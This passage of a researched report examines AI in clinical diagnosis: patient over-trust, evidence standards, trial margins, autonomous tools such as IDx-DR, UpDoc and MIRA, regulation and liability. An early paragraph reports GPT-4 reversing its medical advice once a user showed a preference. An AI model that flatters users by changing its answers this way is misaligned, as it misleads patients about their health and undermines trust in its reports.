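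Patients also have trouble telling a justified dispute from a false one. In a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated written answers to medical questions. They could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*.

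A chatbot's answer may depend on how the patient asks. A patient interviewed for *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) noticed that GPT-4 gave advice and then reversed it once the user showed a preference. Patients may therefore get the chatbot to dispute a diagnosis they dislike or give them the reassurance they want.

An AI's agreement with the doctor can also mislead a patient. The physician writing in the Hindustan Times points out that a doctor and a patient may be consulting the same AI without knowing it. If the doctor took a wrong diagnosis from a model, a patient who checks it with that model will probably see it confirmed and may mistake one opinion for two.

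Disagreement can also affect how patients see their doctor. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, had 135 US adults talk about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Disagreement made participants see the medical question as more uncertain, and this in turn lowered their trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. (Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* links the laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract links it to agreement.)

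The doctor in this experiment was software, and the doctor brought in the AI, so a patient who checks privately might react differently. Participants also couldn't tell whether the doctor or the AI was right. Losing some trust in a doctor is sensible if the AI has found a real error and harmful if it hasn't, and the experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors explain why an AI might disagree, for example because its data come mostly from a different population.

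Some of the loss of trust may not depend on disagreement. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 points when nobody mentioned AI, 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis and 3.66 when the doctor used it only for administration.

### Habits that may help patients

Researchers have tested several useful habits on chatbots, but mostly with written cases or simulated patients.

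The best-supported way for patients to ask a chatbot is to give the facts without suggesting a diagnosis. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation, every chatbot was more accurate with the neutral patient than with the one who pushed a diagnosis. They did not test giving the facts first and a suspicion afterwards, though this seems a sensible compromise for someone who wants the suspicion considered. A patient checking a doctor's diagnosis could describe the symptoms in a new conversation and leave the diagnosis out until the chatbot has answered. This would keep the model blind to the doctor's opinion, but it is also untested with patients.

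The facts a patient gives an AI should be as complete as possible, since the models in the Oxford experiment did much better with the full scenario. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and examination findings, over-triage of non-urgent problems fell from 95% to 34%, but under-triage of emergencies did not improve. A normal reading at home is therefore a poor reason to ignore worrying symptoms.

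A patient can also ask the chatbot to consider all the possibilities, which brought small gains in the simulation. Asking what would change the answer is untested, but it seems worthwhile because it can show the patient which symptoms to look for. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free-text answers already made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Asking how confident the chatbot is seems much less useful. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged.

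The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists preparing questions for a doctor's visit among the uses of these tools. Preparing questions is safer than using a tool to decide whether to go, because a doctor will hear the questions. The PreA trial gives this use some indirect support, although PreA was a purpose-built hospital system, not a chatbot that patients chose themselves.

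The most important habit is not to let a reassuring answer delay urgent care. None of these studies tested this as a rule for patients, but it follows from the errors they found. Patients who treat a chatbot's advice only as a reason to seek help sooner, never as a reason to wait, would make some unnecessary visits but avoid most of the danger from under-triage. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* advises people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek medical care directly. On that advice, the man with heart failure should get help for his breathlessness without waiting for the chatbot's answer.

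## What evidence would justify relying on AI first

Letting an AI go first can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence. For the man with heart failure, it could mean that the AI's list is already on the screen when the doctor opens his record, but she examines him and decides. It could also mean that software sorts patients as they arrive and puts him among those who can wait. Or it could mean that he sees no doctor, and an app tells him to take an extra water tablet.

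| What the AI does first | What researchers need to show | The mistake that is hardest to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a clinician, who decides | Clinicians decide better if they see the advice first than if they see it second or not at all | A wrong answer that the clinician adopts |
| Decides which patients a clinician sees, or how soon | Very few of the patients it turns away or delays are seriously ill | A sick patient whom nobody examines |
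| Acts alone | Patients do at least as well as under the care it replaces | Any error, until the patient gets worse |

An AI that passes one of these tests may fail another. If doctors follow its bad advice and reject its good advice, the AI could do better alone than as an adviser. Software that sorts people with chest pain may be more dangerous than software that acts alone on a minor complaint.

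### The steps of proof

The first evidence to gather is the AI's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, because it is easy to measure and a bad result is enough to rule out relying on the AI first. The hospital can test the AI on recent cases that were not in its training data. Better still, it can run the AI during live care without showing anyone the output, which is called shadow deployment. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, told the University of Pennsylvania's Penn LDI that hospitals should treat local validation as non-negotiable. His example was the Epic Sepsis Model, whose vendor had reported good performance.

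An accuracy figure also depends on which cases the AI declined to answer. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care in which the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had selected simple complaints. Declining can be the safe choice. But if an AI makes a recommendation for 79 of 100 patients and gets 75 right, its 95% accuracy applies only to those 79, and the other 21 still need a clinician.

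Shadow deployment can't show what clinicians would do with the AI's answers. To learn that, researchers have to run a trial that compares seeing the AI's answer first with seeing it second, as Everett and colleagues did with written cases. A full trial would have four groups: clinicians alone, clinicians who see the AI first, clinicians who see it second, and the AI alone. Researchers need the first group to tell whether the advice did harm and the last to tell whether the clinicians added anything. Such a trial would have to be large. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between physicians using their assistant and the assistant alone, but the odds ratio of 1.24 had a confidence interval from 0.45 to 3.44, so either could have been much better.

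The trial should report errors separately for each group of patients. It may also need to follow patients until they recover or get worse, which matters more when doctors don't fully understand how the decision affects the outcome. Good evidence shows that treating advanced retinal disease saves sight, so a tool that finds more of it probably helps. The link between a neater treatment plan and better health is much weaker, and in the Kenyan trial better records did not lead to a clear drop in treatment failure.

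Researchers then need to test what happens when the AI is wrong or unavailable. They can plant errors in its output, as in the experiments on over-reliance, and switch it off for a day. When a computer fault kept some images from the AI in GEMINI, every woman still had two human readers. A clinic that had dismissed its second reader would lack that backup and couldn't restore it the same day.

Monitoring, the last step, has to continue for as long as the AI is in use, because the AI, the equipment and the patients all change. A hospital can keep a fixed set of its own cases and rerun the AI on them after each update, although that won't reveal a change in the patients. Monitoring is hardest when only the patients the AI flags go on to a specialist, because the clinic learns little about whether the others were ill. The clinic can check by also sending a specialist a random sample of the patients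 the AI cleared. If 1% of cleared patients are ill, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure its size precisely.

### How large a loss to accept

For the second and third uses, a non-inferiority trial is often sufficient, especially where patients would otherwise get no care. Its result can depend on the margin, the largest loss the researchers will accept.

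In the earlier example, human readers find 80 of every 100 cancers, and researchers would accept 5 fewer. If one radiologist alone would find 70, the second reader adds 10. A margin of 10 would then be far too generous for an AI replacing the second reader, because an AI that added almost nothing could pass. Researchers therefore estimate how much the second reader adds and require the AI to keep a good part of it. Keeping half gives a margin of 5.

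Expressing a non-inferiority margin as a number of patients helps clinicians and patients judge whether the time saved is worth the risk. If a programme screens 100,000 women and 800 have cancer, missing an extra 5 of every 100 cancers means 40 more missed cancers in each round. MASAI's margin, a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, comes to about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women.

A stricter margin requires more patients, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. With the usual statistical settings, a trial with a margin of 5 points needs about 1,000 women with cancer in each group. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 125,000 women per group. Halving the margin would quadruple both figures. This puts some pressure on researchers to choose a wide margin, so they need to set and justify it before they see any data.

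Non-inferiority trials can be misleading even with a sensible margin. If clinicians in the AI group ignore the AI, the two groups will have similar results, and the AI may be judged non-inferior even though nobody relied on it. Also, if each new version only has to come within 5 points of the last, performance could fall 15 points over three updates even though every version passed its test, so each version needs to be compared with the original standard of care.

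### What zero misses can prove

Developers sometimes report that an AI missed nobody. How reassuring that is depends on how many sick patients it had the chance to miss. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n diseased patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an AI misses none of 300 diseased patients, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because an AI that misses 1 in 100 will get through 300 without an error about one time in 20. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients when none are missed. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the AI would have to miss none of 3,000 diseased patients. If it misses even one of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

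Only diseased patients count towards n. If 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer, researchers must screen about 37,500 to include 300 with the disease. The rule also applies to each group separately. If 30 of the 300 come from one ethnic minority, the miss rate in that group could still be about 10% even if the AI missed none of them. The calculation also assumes that the reference test reveals every miss, which a short follow-up may not do.

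### Retinal screening without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness if doctors find the damage in time. With IDx-DR, a staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a clinician reading the photographs first.

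In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, in 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. The trial compared the software's results with the diagnoses of expert graders, who worked from more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the goals set in advance, 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for the first ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the goal. The FDA authorised IDx-DR that year and has since authorised competitors, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

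Whether an AI tool that misses one sick patient in eight is fit to act alone depends on the care it replaces. According to Dai and Singh, fewer than 15% of US patients with diabetes get the recommended yearly examination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If 150 typical patients see a specialist who never errs, she finds 30 cases. If all 1,000 have the AI test, it finds about 174 cases, misses 26 and refers about 74 healthy people. The 174 benefit only if they keep their specialist appointments, but the AI still finds far more cases than the specialist does. In a country that already screens nearly everyone well, the same 26 misses could make the AI worse than current care.

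Several features made this a suitable task for AI. The question is narrow, and experts with better images can determine the correct answer. A human takes over when a result is positive or unreadable. The disease usually develops slowly, so a yearly test gives the system another chance to detect it, though it may miss the same eye again for the same reason. Unlike with a chatbot, patients don't have to know which symptoms matter. But they may take a normal result to mean that their eyes are healthy, even though the software hasn't checked for glaucoma.

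### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

UpDoc goes beyond finding disease to changing treatment. People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin may need a new dose every few days until their blood sugar settles, and few can see a doctor that often. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose.

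A doctor might, for example, start a patient on 10 units of insulin and set the software to add 2 units every three days while his morning blood sugar is too high, up to a maximum of 40. The doctor gives the first opinion by writing this rule, although the software then makes each change, such as from 18 to 20 units, without a clinician's approval. The software may also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to Hindustan Times.

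HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) dates the clearance to 23 December 2025 and the public launch to 25 June 2026. The company describes UpDoc as the first cleared platform of its kind to let patients talk to language models. But the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same readings and settings always produce the same dose. The language model could cause harm mainly through the conversation. If it recorded a spoken reading of 118 as 180, the rule would calculate the dose for 180.

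The FDA cleared UpDoc after judging it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin system already on the market. The decision summary describes usability studies with patients and clinicians but lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", so the clearance doesn't prove that patients do better with UpDoc.

A randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023 tested the same technology in patients, according to Digital Health Insights. Medical Economics reports that patients using a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The effect was large, but a trial of 32 patients over eight weeks is too small and short to reveal rare overdoses.

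UpDoc's clearance also includes an update plan that lets the company make six kinds of change without a new application, such as adding a language or a new insulin product. The company must rerun its software tests and pass all of them, and no change may alter the core clinical decisions. Such a plan suits fixed rules well, but an LLM that makes the diagnosis itself would be much harder to test this way because its answers can vary between runs.

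Utah has started to let an AI renew some prescriptions by itself. Penn LDI points out that renewing a stable medicine is less risky than diagnosing disease, but that no machine had been allowed to prescribe independently before. Doctors seem to prefer similar starting points. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* reports a survey of about 2,700 physicians. As an early setting for prescribing AI, 73.7% chose cases with standard treatment guidelines and 55.2% chose decisions about whether to continue a current therapy. Only 1.7% chose none, but two-thirds valued their own autonomy above the AI's effectiveness.

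### The case for going further

Reading retinal photographs and following insulin rules are much simpler than managing a patient who arrives with abdominal pain. The best recent evidence that AI could manage such patients comes from MIRA, which Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues describe in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (*Nature*, 2026).

MIRA works inside a copy of a hospital record system. It questions a simulated patient, another AI whose answers come from a real patient's notes. It then orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis, prescribes treatment and arranges admission, choosing from more than 85,000 options. The researchers used over 500 real emergency cases. Nature Asia reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly and physicians 78.1%. On the 311 cases used for the comparison, that is about 273 correct diagnoses for MIRA and 243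 for physicians.

Earlier studies mostly gave the AI a finished case and asked for an answer. MIRA had to decide what to ask and which tests to order, which is much closer to what giving the first opinion would involve. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA's base model is already out of date, so a current one might do better.

Emanuel and his co-authors make the broader argument in their August 2026 JAMA article. They expect AI-only care to be the best available for taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's view, quoted by Khosla Ventures, that it will be medicine's "economy class".

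AMIE, a Google system, chose appropriate treatment in 90% of simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care physicians, according to epocrates. In another study, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

The JAMA article predicts that doctors will overrule good advice. It cites research in which people distrusted algorithms even after learning that the algorithms were more accurate, and experts distrusted them most. It also compares medicine with chess, where teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone but had lost that advantage by 2017.

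The shortage of doctors is another argument for relying on AI first. Bergman told Penn LDI that helping existing clinicians work faster can't make up for a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, whereas an AI that handles some care alone adds capacity. When patients wait weeks or drive for hours to see anyone, AI should be compared with that limited access rather than with a good doctor who is readily available.

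### Tidy cases, missing outcomes and nobody to check

MIRA's cases were easier than those on an ordinary shift. *Nature* published the reviewers' comments on the first submitted version, which the researchers later revised. One reviewer pointed out that the dataset excluded patients with ambiguous diagnoses and included only people who had needed admission. An AI that gives the first opinion in an emergency department must also recognise the many people who can go home.

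In a sense, human doctors had already given the first opinion. The simulated patient could only repeat a history that a clinician had taken and recorded. When MIRA ordered a test that the original team had not done, the system returned "N/A". The available results therefore reflected what the first doctors had suspected. This doesn't explain why MIRA beat the physicians in the comparison, since they had the same help, but it makes both scores a poor guide to accuracy with a new patient.

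The comparison may also have favoured MIRA. In the first version, the physicians were four residents and two specialists, none of them board-certified in emergency medicine. A reviewer also found that one measure of prescribing, on which the AI scored 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%, was lopsided. The AI was told to list every medicine, while a physician who wrote "continue home meds" scored zero. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing adds that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors. Its lead came mainly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. The gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections, which are among the most common reasons for emergency visits.

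Xing also mentions an earlier study of AMIE with real patients, in which the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than the AI's. Midhun Parakkal Unni says MIRA's language model may have been trained on papers based on the same patient records. MIRA's developers present it as a co-pilot in TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

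In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to the kind of measurement behind the JAMA article. He argues that decades of work on health care quality have taught doctors that better scores on measurable steps don't always mean better care. An AI can choose the recommended test more often without any patient living longer. The JAMA article points out that current rules on liability and payment make it hard to test AI alone in clinics. That complaint is fair and supports allowing careful trials, but it doesn't justify assuming their results.

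The insulin trial is the best answer to Ranji on their list because it measured patient outcomes. Its success supports automating a rule that a doctor has chosen, but it is much weaker evidence for letting an AI diagnose patients.

Autonomy also removes an independent check. MIRA was wrong in about 38 of the 311 cases and the physicians in about 68. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 8 cases, so physicians working alone would have been right in 30 of MIRA's 38 failures but wrong in 60 cases that MIRA got right. In those 90 cases, a doctor who could overrule MIRA would improve the results only if she were more than twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Many clinicians in the trials could not tell wrong answers from right ones that reliably.

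The JAMA argument requires evidence that AI is consistently better in real care, which nobody has yet shown for most diagnosis. Where AI is consistently better, a clinic can keep human checks without having a doctor approve every answer. For example, doctors could examine a random sample of patients and everyone for whom the AI's answer is uncertain.

### What regulators require

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians can be used in patient care without the FDA reviewing any evidence, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes it from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) gives the current interpretation of that exclusion and replaces a version published three weeks earlier.

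Software must meet four criteria to avoid being classed as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that it must not analyse medical images, so the tools used in breast screening remain devices. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the other three: the software must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health care professional, and let her review the basis for them independently so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

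Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device rules. Under the January revision, the agency intends not to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The same policy now covers some risk scores, such as software that estimates future heart risk from established data, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. If the software predicted an imminent event, it would be a regulated device.

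None of the four criteria concerns whether the clinician forms her own view before she sees the recommendation. They depend on her being able to check it, but experiments on over-reliance show how often people who can check advice accept it when it is wrong. The legal scholar Price makes the related point in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded hospitals, have little time for the oversight that the rules expect of them.

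The FDA is considering a different approach for devices built on generative AI, including LLMs. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, with comments open until 19 October. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scheme that would rate each device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The device would be tested first on benchmarks and then in conditions closer to practice, ranging from tests on old patient records to shadow deployment and, where the risk warrants it, a randomised trial.

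The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would bring useful tools to patients sooner but make the random checks of cleared patients much more important. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is not policy. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

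Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would go further and license autonomous AI much as states license doctors. Under their proposal, an AI would have to at least match the median recent candidate's score on medical licensing exams, then treat patients under supervision. It would then get a licence for a limited range of work, renewed every year or two. The exams seem to be the weakest part, since language models that do well on written cases can do much worse with people. The supervised period would supply the evidence now missing.

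In the European Union, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing device law applies in the meantime. The Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it specifies that those people should be aware of automation bias.

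### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

A doctor who overrules an AI also has to consider the risk of a lawsuit, and two experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry is justified. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of her.

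Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when no AI was used and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist. The study's two experiments used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together.

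If real juries reason this way, doctors will face legal pressure to agree with the AI whether it gives its opinion first or second. An AI-second workflow may make the pressure worse, because it leaves a record of the doctor's own answer, the AI's warning and her decision to ignore it. Doctors might also avoid using AI for the patients about whom they are most likely to disagree with it, as Price and colleagues predict in earlier work cited by Dai and Singh. Those are the uncertain cases in which a second opinion could be most useful.

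When the AI acts alone, there may be no doctor to sue. The maker of IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for its system's errors. That promise is easier to make for a system that answers one narrow question than for one that makes general diagnoses. Under the licensing proposal, the clinic or hospital that uses the AI would carry much of the responsibility.
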